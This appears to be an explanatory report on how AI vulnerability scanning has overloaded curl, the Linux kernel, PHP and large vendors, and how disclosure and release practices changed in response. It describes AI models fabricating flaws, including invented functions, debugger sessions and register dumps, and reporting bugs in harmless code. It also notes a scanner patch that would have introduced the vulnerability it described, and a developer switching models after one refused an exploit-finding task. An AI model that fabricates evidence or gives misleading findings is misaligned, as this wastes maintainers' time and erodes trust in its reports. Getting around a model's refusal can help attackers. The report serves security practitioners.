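According to Ding and colleagues, by mid-2025 about 5% of submissions to curl's bug bounty were valid and about 20% were "AI slop", fluent machine-written text that described no real flaw. The remaining three quarters were neither valid nor recognisable as slop. Some may have come from people who misread the code, and others from language models whose work was harder to spot.

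*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, describes a report of an invented flaw in curl. The report named a dangerous function and described a crash. As proof, it included the contents of the processor's registers and a session from gdb, a debugger that lets programmers stop a running program and look inside it. The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the session and register contents were made up. Such evidence is normally convincing because a debugger session suggests that the reporter ran the program and watched it fail, and register contents can show whether an attacker would control what the processor does next.

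A maintainer can see within seconds that a function is missing. But honest reporters also get names wrong or work from an old version, so the maintainer may still have to follow the described steps before rejecting the report. Stenberg's slides mention burnout from telling people "This isn't real" many times a day.

Ding and colleagues cite two experiments that help explain why models reported flaws that didn't exist. In one, models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, as if the request implied there was something to find. In the other, researchers changed the names in a program but not what it did, and the models' assessments changed dramatically. Both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they tested older models than those in use now.

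curl was also receiving good reports. In his weekly letter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg listed six new reports, two of them clearly slop and one a real flaw, and mentioned "many" hours of checking. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By January he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish trade paper quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. AISLE, a security company that scans curl with its own AI tools, argues that mass use of AI ruined the typical report but improved the best ones. AISLE sells such tools, but curl's records support the second point, since AISLE's engineers account for 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

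curl had paid bug bounties since April 2019. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that they would stop on 31 January 2026. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project argued that money gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith. The team also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. By 12 February fewer reports were coming in, but Stenberg wrote in a letter that day that slop had already reached the new inbox. He later called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and on 1 March the team returned to HackerOne, still without bounties.

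### More reports, and most of them accurate

From then on, slop almost disappeared and the number of reports rose. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who sent nonsense, but it can hardly explain why the remaining reports improved so much. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, git and Django, described the same change when Stenberg asked them in an online poll, so better AI tools probably had more to do with it than the end of curl's bounty.

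In April, curl was already receiving reports at a little over double the 2025 rate. In May it received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, another of Stenberg's posts. On average, about 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in October that slop had been "practically gone" since spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

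With twice as many reports, each about three times as likely to be a real vulnerability, curl's team has roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, which would have been a record. By 17 November, the team had confirmed 81, or about one every four days.

In early April, he said he was spending "hours per day" on security reports. In May, he wrote that his wife had voiced concern for the first time about how much he worked. In his letter of 12 June, he reported that eighteen vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier.

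### Why a better report takes longer to assess

According to Stenberg's October slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

A maintainer can close an invented report as soon as one central claim turns out to be false. If a report is technically correct, the maintainer faces the harder task of deciding whether the behaviour is a security problem. That means checking whether the documentation already warns of it, whether an attacker could trigger it, and whether any real application uses curl in that way. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at judging this, though he adds that human reporters are too. His letter of 11 April describes seven reports, of which the team confirmed one. Several recent reports had turned out to be cases of unclear documentation. His next letter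 recounts that, a week later, he confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew it as "just a bug".

In one case, a dispute over whether a bug deserved a CVE record continued for more than six months after the bug was fixed. When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate covers the name in the address. A wildcard certificate covers every name under a domain, and curl wrongly accepted one for a name that began with a dot. The maintainers fixed this on 8 December 2025 and added tests, but decided that an attack was too unlikely to justify a CVE record. The internet's naming system does not allow names that begin with a dot, so the victim's own computer would need a special entry for one, and the attacker would also have to run a fake site with a matching certificate. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes, which asked curl for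 its reasons in February, May and June. On 24 June it agreed with curl.

For each confirmed flaw, the team also has to work out which versions contain it and write an advisory, ideally with the reporter's help. Stenberg takes the decision to confirm a flaw seriously, partly because a CVE record for a harmless bug also wastes other people's time. curl has billions of installations, so each new record prompts security teams around the world to run checks and updates.

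By the backlog arithmetic from the Pixread example, curl's position therefore worsened because more reports arrived and each took more hours. Tools that write patches save less time than one might hope, because they mostly speed up patch writing, which was already short.

Reporters can reduce the time it takes to handle a report. Stenberg asks them to begin with a few sentences, written by a person, that explain the problem and the harm it could do. AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. He also wants a small program that reproduces the flaw, the earliest affected version and a proposed patch, even an imperfect one. Producing that program used to be the hardest part of a reporter's job, but with AI it now takes "just a prompt or two".

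### A month off and a public queue

In July 2026 the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. They used the time to rest, review pending changes and write documentation. Stenberg received one report by private email and ignored it. Ordinary bug reports and proposed changes piled up a little, and the team worked through them in the following weeks.

Stenberg thinks the pause may be the project's best decision in a long while. It clearly helped the people on the project, but there is little evidence on whether it was safe. No emergency came up in July, but researchers may have held their reports until August, and Stenberg wrote that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

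The team next narrowed the embargo. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post any flaw of low or medium severity in curl's public issue tracker, where anyone can comment on it or suggest a fix. Only high and critical flaws stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly proved to be below high severity, so the change makes nearly the whole queue public. Stenberg doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work. Outsiders were already feeding each published fix to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps, and they can now do so before the release.

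Attackers can also read the tracker, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this for flaws that would do little harm. Refusing to deal with minor flaws would not work, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation will then issue the CVE record.

The maintainers have also adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many new reports describe a strange sequence of calls or a combination of options that no real program is likely to use. The maintainers now classify more of these as ordinary bugs, which affects how to interpret the results that follow.

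### The 45 claims of November 2026

curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, and another 23 findings that the scanner itself classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg turned the 45 claims into separate public issues with a script and "lots of manual fiddling", and he spread them over several days to spare the team. By 18 November the maintainers had reached a first verdict on every one. They had not yet looked at the other 23.

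The table compares the verdicts with those on curl's other reports in 2026. The last figure in the right-hand column is the remainder after subtracting the two above it. It is approximate because the share of vulnerabilities comes from April.

| curl's verdict | OSS Scanner's 45 claims | Other reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) | about 15–16% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) | about 43% |
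| Neither | 4 (9%) | about 41% |

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), compared with fewer than 60% of other reports. It was worse at identifying vulnerabilities, although curl's stricter standard lowered its score. All five confirmed vulnerabilities are low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium.

Most of the 36 ordinary bugs were theoretical. People usually report a bug after curl does something unexpected, but no user had run into these. Of the other four findings, three were not bugs. A maintainer who applied the patch proposed in the fourth without reading it would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

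Some suggested patches were almost exactly what the code needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The team dealt with 30 of the 41 problems in under two weeks, leaving 11 open on 18 November. Findings classed as ordinary bugs didn't need an advisory or a CVE record, but the team still had to fix them.

Stenberg did not publish a count of the hours. In his slides, he quotes an estimate from Contrast Security that allows an engineer 30 minutes to review each finding from an AI scan. At that rate, the 45 claims would take 22.5 hours. Stenberg's own range starts at hours per report. At two hours each, the claims would take 90 hours, more than two full working weeks for one person, before anyone fixes anything. These totals are only illustrations. In practice, several maintainers worked "fiercely" for days while other people's reports kept arriving.

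Earlier in November, VulnCheck counted 34 reports in curl's tracker. The maintainers had rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were pending. The later total of five confirmed flaws is one lower, either because the team changed its mind about one, which its process allows, or because VulnCheck had included someone else's report.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in years, so it would be unfair to judge the scanner by this delivery alone. While uploading a file, curl could keep using memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, make curl run the data as code. An attack would need an upload of about the right size and a precise arrangement of memory on the victim's machine, so Stenberg thinks a crash is far more likely than code execution.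 The team still rated the flaw high, its first such rating since October 2023.

The team confirmed this flaw within hours of receiving the report, which included a complete setup for reproducing the attack. It then moved the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and shipped the fix along with those for 21 less serious flaws. The team can evidently confirm a good report quickly when the danger is obvious. It spends most of its time on minor cases, where the facts are clear but it is hard to judge how much they matter.

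Stenberg still welcomes bug reports that improve curl, but he wrote that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### How far curl can stand for other projects

Stenberg's October slides list more than two dozen projects with the same overload, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark. The list covers only projects whose maintainers chose to speak up, so it doesn't show what share of all projects is affected.

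curl is unusual in ways that pull in different directions. It has had five official outside audits, and automated tools test its code continuously. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned about 178,000 lines of curl in May, its report opened with a remark that few C programs had had so much testing. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after hours of review the team was left with one, of low severity, as Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes. Garrity counts the rest as three false positives and one ordinary bug. A week-long review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, produced 22 issues and likewise only one confirmed vulnerability by 12 June. In software with less scrutiny behind it, a scanner should find more serious flaws, and a larger share of its claims should hold up.

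Because curl is well known, it gets more reports than an obscure library would. But it also has a full-time leader, experienced maintainers and an established procedure for handling reports, while many projects depend on one volunteer. The methods that helped curl may not work for those projects. A public queue reduces maintainers' work only if outsiders help.

Lbath and colleagues give the range of confirmed reports as about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at the cryptography library wolfSSL. The 97% almost certainly comes from Todd Ouska's count of OSS Scanner reports at wolfSSL, which includes ordinary bugs as valid. Counted the same way, 91% of the reports in curl's November delivery from the scanner were valid. Vulnerabilities made up 11% of the claims at curl and, going by CVE records, 7% at wolfSSL, so the two projects received much the same material from the scanner. The 5%, by contrast,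 is the share of valid reports among everything that strangers sent to curl's paid bounty a year earlier, often using weaker models.

wolfSSL differs from curl in having a company behind it, the same one that first let Stenberg work on curl full time. wolfSSL spends thousands of dollars a month on testing its code with AI models and has built two analysis tools, Fenrir and Skoll. Even so, Mythos Preview found flaws that this testing had missed, and they led to eight CVE records. The release that fixed them covered 22 vulnerabilities, one critical and ten high, according to *Why is wolfSSL reporting so many CVEs?*. curl has had far fewer severe flaws. wolfSSL has around two million lines of code, more than ten times as many as curl, and mistakes in cryptography tend to be serious.

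wolfSSL says it has kept its average time from report to fix at 36 hours, even during a month of heavy and mostly valid AI reporting. This figure is self-reported, and an average can hide a few slow cases. The company also says it received far fewer reports than other projects because its engineers' earlier scanning had already found many flaws that outsiders would otherwise have reported.

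## The Linux kernel: duplicate findings, embargoes and faster releases

The maintainers of the Linux kernel went further than curl, and five months earlier. Since May 2026 they have told anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, even if it is severe.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and it manages memory, files, network connections and hardware on most web servers and every Android phone. Separate groups of maintainers look after its parts, called subsystems, such as networking or the file systems. A kernel fix passes through several groups, most of which never see the original report, whereas at curl a handful of people take a report from first reading to release.

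### How a fix reaches users

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page asks reporters to write to the maintainers of the affected subsystem and, in most cases, to copy in the kernel's security team. The team is a private mailing list of officers who help check reports and find the right people. The reporter supplies the affected versions, a description of the bug and a way to reproduce it. The maintainers then confirm the bug and write a fix, or review one that the reporter proposes.

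Subsystem maintainers pass accepted changes up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what enters the main code. Most Linux computers run older versions, so other maintainers, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, copy important fixes into the ones that still receive support, known as stable kernels. This copying, called backporting, takes extra work where the old code differs from the new.

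The fixes then go to the distributions, which package Linux for users. Engineers at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, combine the stable fixes with their own changes, then build, test and publish new kernels. Debian relies largely on volunteers for the same job. Finally, administrators install the update and usually have to restart the machine.

Kernel maintainers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to give others time for testing and large rollouts. This embargo starts when the fix is ready, whereas Project Zero's 90 days start with the report. The distributions coordinate on a separate private list, where the embargo starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel documentation therefore advises reporters not to contact that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

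### The same bug from many people

On 17 May 2026, Torvalds wrote that a flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux (2026) reported. The main problem was duplication, because different people were running the same tools on the same code. Tom's Hardware explained that a private list makes this worse because people submitting reports cannot see what others have already sent. Maintainers spent their time pointing people to earlier reports and fixes.

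The documentation attributes "a significant fraction" of the reports to AI-assisted code review but gives no number. Duplicates are only part of the security team's workload, because most bugs that reach the team are ordinary bugs and many others have already been fixed in newer versions.

The security team based the new rule on its experience that several researchers find the same bug with AI at about the same time, "often on the same day". Finders should report such a bug publicly but withhold the program that triggers it, which maintainers can request privately. Attackers can still learn from the report where the bug is, and withholding the trigger protects users less than it once did because, according to the same page, AI tools can often write one.

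Public reporting makes triage easier because reporters can search the archive before writing, and any developer can point out a duplicate or help with the fix. But maintainers now have to write the fix while attackers can read about the flaw. Distributions also lose their week of preparation, since fixes for publicly known bugs go out immediately.

The kernel developer Willy Tarreau also wrote rules that move work onto reporters. They resemble Stenberg's requests at curl, but also ask reporters to test the fixes they propose. Tarreau argued that unverified reports waste maintainers' time, while reports from people who have checked both the bug and the fix are usually good enough. His reasoning is recorded in a mailing-list reply by Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026). The documentation also asks reporters to leave alone bugs in files that have one maintainer and haven't changed in over a year,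 because those files probably have hardly any users.

In the May post, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), Torvalds wrote that when AI tools find a bug, "the chances are somebody else found it too," and he too asked people to add something of their own, starting with a patch. Asking every reporter for a patch saves maintainers some writing but gives them more to review. In another weekly note, covered by TechSpot, he complained that a late test version was unusually large, at a stage when changes should be tapering off. He blamed trivial issues found with AI, and AI-written fixes that often added bulk without solving the actual problem.

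### How rare is rediscovery?

Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that 5.7% of privately held zero-days are rediscovered each year. If those rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, a flaw has roughly a one in 900 chance of being rediscovered during a seven-day embargo, so duplicate findings in that window should be very rare.

Both observations may be correct. The estimate is an average over flaws, many of them obscure, that people found using different skills and methods, whereas people who give the same model the same code search in much the same places. The kernel rule applies only to bugs found with AI, and the old average should become inaccurate for those bugs first.

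Still, the security team has not published a duplicate rate, so we can't use its experience to replace the 5.7% figure. We also can't tell from duplicate reports how often attackers find the same flaws, since attackers don't report their findings to the list. But these reports are better evidence of independent discovery than the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, where one company found the same bug twice.

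### Ten weeks of secrecy at PHP

PHP is a programming language used by around 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. If a request hit the memory limit at a particular moment, PHP kept half-prepared data and later treated it as valid. On one common type of server, with default settings, a stranger could use this to run code before the website's own program started.

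The research firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July and reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. OpenAI sent further ways to exploit the flaw on 18 September. By the old estimate, a flaw has about a one in 500 chance of being rediscovered within 13 days, and this one was rediscovered twice in that time. One case doesn't establish a rate, though, and Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI program, which makes it less surprising that both were examining PHP in the same weeks.

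A PHP developer had noticed the first signs in 2024. The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Nobody had a working attack to force a decision, and the few people who knew the code well enough had other duties. Work stalled and restarted for months. Faster scanning or patch writing would not have settled the disagreement. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team has begun moving to majority decisions.

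The working attacks ended the hesitation. From 11 August, several people funded by the Foundation worked on the flaw full time, eventually around the clock and on weekends. PHP released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after the first report.

According to Wiz's own timeline, which Willison reproduces, Wiz found the flaw on 19 August using AI models and within two days had confirmed attacks on Drupal and WordPress, two widely used systems for building websites. After reporting the flaw, it waited four weeks for an acknowledgement.

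In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counted 15 CVEs published since 1 July and 106 reports that the PHP team had closed as duplicates, irreproducible or not vulnerabilities, with a backlog still open. Ruling out a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses an OpenAI model to group reports with the same root cause and to suggest which to read first. This makes duplicates easier to sort, but a person still tries to reproduce each report, sets the severity, and writes or reviews every patch.

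### The end of the embargo

Information about the flaw leaked shortly before the planned release. On 20 October, its CVE identifier and that of a related flaw began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. PHP brought its release forward by a day. Before it came out, Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance like other distributors, shipped the fix to its own users. The Foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

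According to Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026), Amazon had already seen exploitation attempts on 17 October. This was before the identifiers leaked, so the attackers must have heard about the flaw earlier or found it themselves. Giving distributors a patch early lets them all deliver it on the same day, but the security team must then coordinate more parties, any of which can disclose the flaw early.

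### What public clues give away

As in the Pixread example, outsiders can also spot a fix in public code before its release. Kernel developers often publish the fix with a description that omits its importance for security, so that only a closed group knows about the danger. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho, 2026) describes how this failed for a flaw called Dirty Frag. The security developer Brad Spengler posted a link to the fix without comment. Someone using the name _SiCk, who had no inside information, worked out the flaw from the fix, wrote a working exploit and published it on 7 May 2026, five days before the embargo was due to end.

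That took an expert who knew where to look, but AI agents may need less guidance. Willison (2026) reported in August that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy saw attackers probing a website for a particular kind of flaw about ten minutes after a fix had been shared. Madhavapeddy then gave his own agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found it. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which he argues that even a rumour is now enough for attackers to find a flaw before the public patch. This is one developer's experience, and a probe is not a successful attack, but it undermines the practice of fixing flaws quietly in public.

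In an April message to a public security mailing list, Stanley (2026) was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model. Stanley also thought people should write embargoed patches and advisories without AI help, because text typed into a shared AI service might leak. An embargo would then stop the people writing the fix from using AI tools, while finders could go on using them.

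Some subscribers who replied to the message also argued for secrecy. One argument, which Stanley summed up the next day, was that public models are slow and expensive, so "anyone could find this flaw with them" means only that anyone with enough time and money could. Another subscriber distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer and one that a laboratory has to spend a fortune on computing to find. In the end, Stanley advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

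PHP provides the best argument for keeping embargoes. Had Calif published on 11 August, attackers would have had ten weeks to use a flaw that had no fix. Instead, most of the known attack attempts came after the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Two days later, dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded and that most published exploits worked only in laboratory conditions. By 27 October, CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026). On 30 October, however, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

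Some of that was luck, because the flaw was hard to exploit reliably. An embargo also doesn't protect servers that never get the fix. Greig cited a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions too old to receive updates. Secrecy limits how many people can check a patch, and the kernel documentation gives this as a reason to handle most bugs in public. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

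The kernel and PHP cases suggest that different flaws need different disclosure rules. Publishing at once makes sense when maintainers can write a fix in days and several people probably already know about the bug. When a fix needs weeks of difficult design work, secrecy still protects users, even if details leak towards the end. A blanket rule of publishing AI-found bugs at once suits the kernel much better than it would have suited PHP, because the kernel has many developers and frequent releases.

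### Canonical's two-week cycle

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Madhavapeddy's practical conclusion as a need to patch and release faster. In September 2026, Canonical announced that it was moving its Ubuntu kernels to a single two-week release cycle. While users wait for a patch, the company aims to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of public disclosure, or to say clearly that none exists.

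Canonical gives two reasons, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). AI has automated much of the search for bugs, and the kernel community now assigns its own CVE identifiers. It has assigned them to thousands of bugs, on the view that almost any bug affecting a running kernel could be a vulnerability. The number of kernel CVE records has therefore grown partly because of a change in labelling, and it doesn't measure how many bugs AI has found. Canonical's customers still have to respond to each record, whatever caused it.

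On a fixed two-week cycle, a fix that is ready at a random moment waits a week on average for the next release. Regular releases also reduce the need to decide which fixes deserve a special release. But Canonical's engineers have to build and test on a tighter schedule and also write workarounds. Administrators may have to apply a workaround, then install the patch and restart their machines, so faster releases can mean more work for them per flaw.

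### Fixes that miss the release

Maintainers can also fix a security flaw in a project's main code but forget to copy the fix to the latest release, which is the version people use. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca Security calls this a backport gap. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said he had scanned open-source projects for these gaps and that his results were "in the thousands", including serious flaws in well-known projects. This is his own count, his company sells security products, and he did not say how many of the gaps an attacker could exploit.

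The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Many of the changes named the security advisory, so Nisimi could find the gaps easily, and an attacker could do the same. Backporting is mostly manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects had set up a label to trigger automatic backporting but never used it, or the automation did not work properly. Small teams also tend to put new features first.

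Scans like Nisimi's automate the tedious job of comparing the main code with each release. For every missing fix they find, a maintainer has to adapt the fix to the older code, test it and publish another version. A dashboard that counts a flaw as patched once the main code contains the fix would miss this work.

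## Large vendors scanning their own code: did fixing slow down?

Most of the AI findings that reach curl and the Linux kernel come from outsiders. A large company that scans its own products has advantages over such projects because it employs the people who know the code, sets its own release dates, and can look into a finding without first deciding whether to trust a stranger. Several such companies began large AI scans in early 2026 and have since published many times more fixes than before. Two studies from November 2026 checked whether the extra work had slowed them down. Neither found a clear slowdown, but both relied on public records, which leave out flaws a company has found but not yet fixed.

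### Record numbers of fixes

An Anthropic scan of Mozilla's Firefox browser led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Mozilla wrote that its team had been working "around the clock" since February.

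Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox releases in April fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos findings high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the bugs it has made public were 15 and 20 years old.

Google's numbers are larger. Chrome versions 149 and 150, both released in June, fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The next version fixed 370 more, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026).

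Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month. In July it patched a record 570 flaws and cited its own use of AI to explain the jump, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years*. A headline in The Cyber Express' *Firewall Daily* gives 622 for the same release, probably because the two outlets counted flaws in different products. In October, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year.

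Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, is often mentioned alongside these companies, but its figure counts the bugs it found and doesn't show how many it fixed. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Cloudflare has warned that AI does not remove the limits on writing a fix, testing it and shipping it without breaking the code around it.

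Companies also count fixes differently. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find, so three CVE records for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Google documents every security bug that reaches the main version of Chrome. Comparing the two browsers by CVE records therefore greatly understates how much work Mozilla did.

### How Mozilla and Google handled the volume

Mozilla connected the AI models to its existing testing system, so that a model could write and run a test case to check whether a suspected bug was real. Earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla also had to build a process for handling the findings, with steps such as removing duplicates, tracking bugs and getting fixes into releases, and it adjusted this process with the engineers who received the findings.

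Still, more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and others tested them or managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months. If 100 people had shared April's 423 bugs equally, each would have handled about four. curl's few maintainers could not have done this much work, however good the reports were.

Mozilla also saves time by usually not investigating whether an attacker could exploit a bug, the kind of judgement that takes up so much of curl's time. If a test shows a dangerous type of memory error, Mozilla rates the bug high, assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, and fixes it. The drawback is that a "high" rating is a less reliable guide to the actual danger. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs several bugs to take over a machine.

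Google has automated more of the work. By March 2026, outsiders had already sent Chrome more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Sorting a report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. Now software filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month, though it says the saving is hard to measure.

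AI agents then propose several fixes for most vulnerabilities. Another agent critiques the fixes and others write tests, before a developer reviews the result. Google says the test-writing agents can save up to weeks of a developer's time. It has also changed its bug bounty to favour reports that add to what its own scans find and that its automated system can process easily.

Google is also speeding up its releases. It is moving to a major version of Chrome every two weeks and security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week. Users have to restart the browser before a fix takes effect, and Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

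Mozilla and Google explain in these accounts how a company with enough engineers can multiply its output. But they are describing their own work, and companies that fell behind have less reason to publish such posts.

### Thirteen firms with early access to Mythos

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied a wider group of firms. It compared 13 "Glasswing firms" (Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join the program because Anthropic's rules barred companies under Chinese control from all of its models. For each firm, Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the program's April launch.

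The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares growth at the firms with access to growth at the firms without it. For example, if disclosures triple in the first group and rise by half in the second, the estimated effect is a doubling, because 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. This is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. In simplified form, Mosk's equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

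where N is the number of vulnerabilities that a firm published in a month. The firm effect allows for some firms always publishing more than others, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access went with an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 more disclosures per firm and month on top of an earlier average of 29.

The result holds up in several checks. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms made little difference. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities also rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra flaws were not mainly minor ones.

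The increase is even larger in the raw numbers, where the average Glasswing firm went from 29 disclosures a month to 116. Mosk's main equation gives a small vendor as much weight as Microsoft, while the raw average depends heavily on the largest firms. Growth was uneven, as the table shows. Oracle and Intel were not launch partners, though either may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program in June.

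| Firm | Monthly average, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Intel | 26 | 13 | 18 |

The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm per month to 32, while reports from outsiders tripled from 18 to 54. The public records do not name a finder for the remaining flaws. Internal finds account for about a third of the increase in flaws found, and the firms had to handle many more outside reports at the same time.

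### How much of the increase is due to Mythos?

The 120% figure depends on using Chinese firms as the comparison group. Most are much smaller than the Glasswing firms, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If the authorities had begun to hold back more flaws in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of this. The number of vulnerabilities that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 a month before the launch to about 62 after it.

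Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, and found a much smaller increase of about 40%. The evidence for this increase is also weaker, since it is statistically significant in one test but not in another. The comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 firms may have received access in June. The Glasswing firms published most of their extra flaws after May, so the shorter period probably explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the 26 firms could use Anthropic's public models, while Chinese firms could not.

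A further check supports that explanation. Anthropic released the public model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from that month on, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%. The firms with access clearly published many more flaws, but Mythos alone shouldn't get the credit for all of them.

### Testing for a slowdown

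Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative to measure how quickly vendors fix flaws. The Initiative records when it notifies a vendor and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. The test covered 658 flaws that the Initiative reported between October 2025 and June 2026. For this test, Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with other vendors outside China, not with the Chinese firms.

The best estimate is that the Glasswing firms became about 28% faster at fixing flaws, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% faster to 13% slower. Mosk's statement that the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% refers to the slower end of that interval. A typical fix took around 110 days before the launch, so fixes could have become two weeks slower without the test detecting it. A second measure, the share of flaws fixed within 90 days, is too imprecise to be of much use.

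Two features of the data make a slowdown harder to see. First, like other fix-time figures, the average includes only finished fixes. If an overloaded vendor received ten reports in June, fixed the six easy ones by August and had not finished the other four by late October, the average would cover only the six quick fixes.

The other difficulty is that the test covers the part of the queue where delays are least likely to appear. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors a 120-day deadline, and people outside the company know that the flaw exists. A vendor with too much to do would sensibly handle these reports on time and postpone some of its own discoveries, which have no outside deadline.

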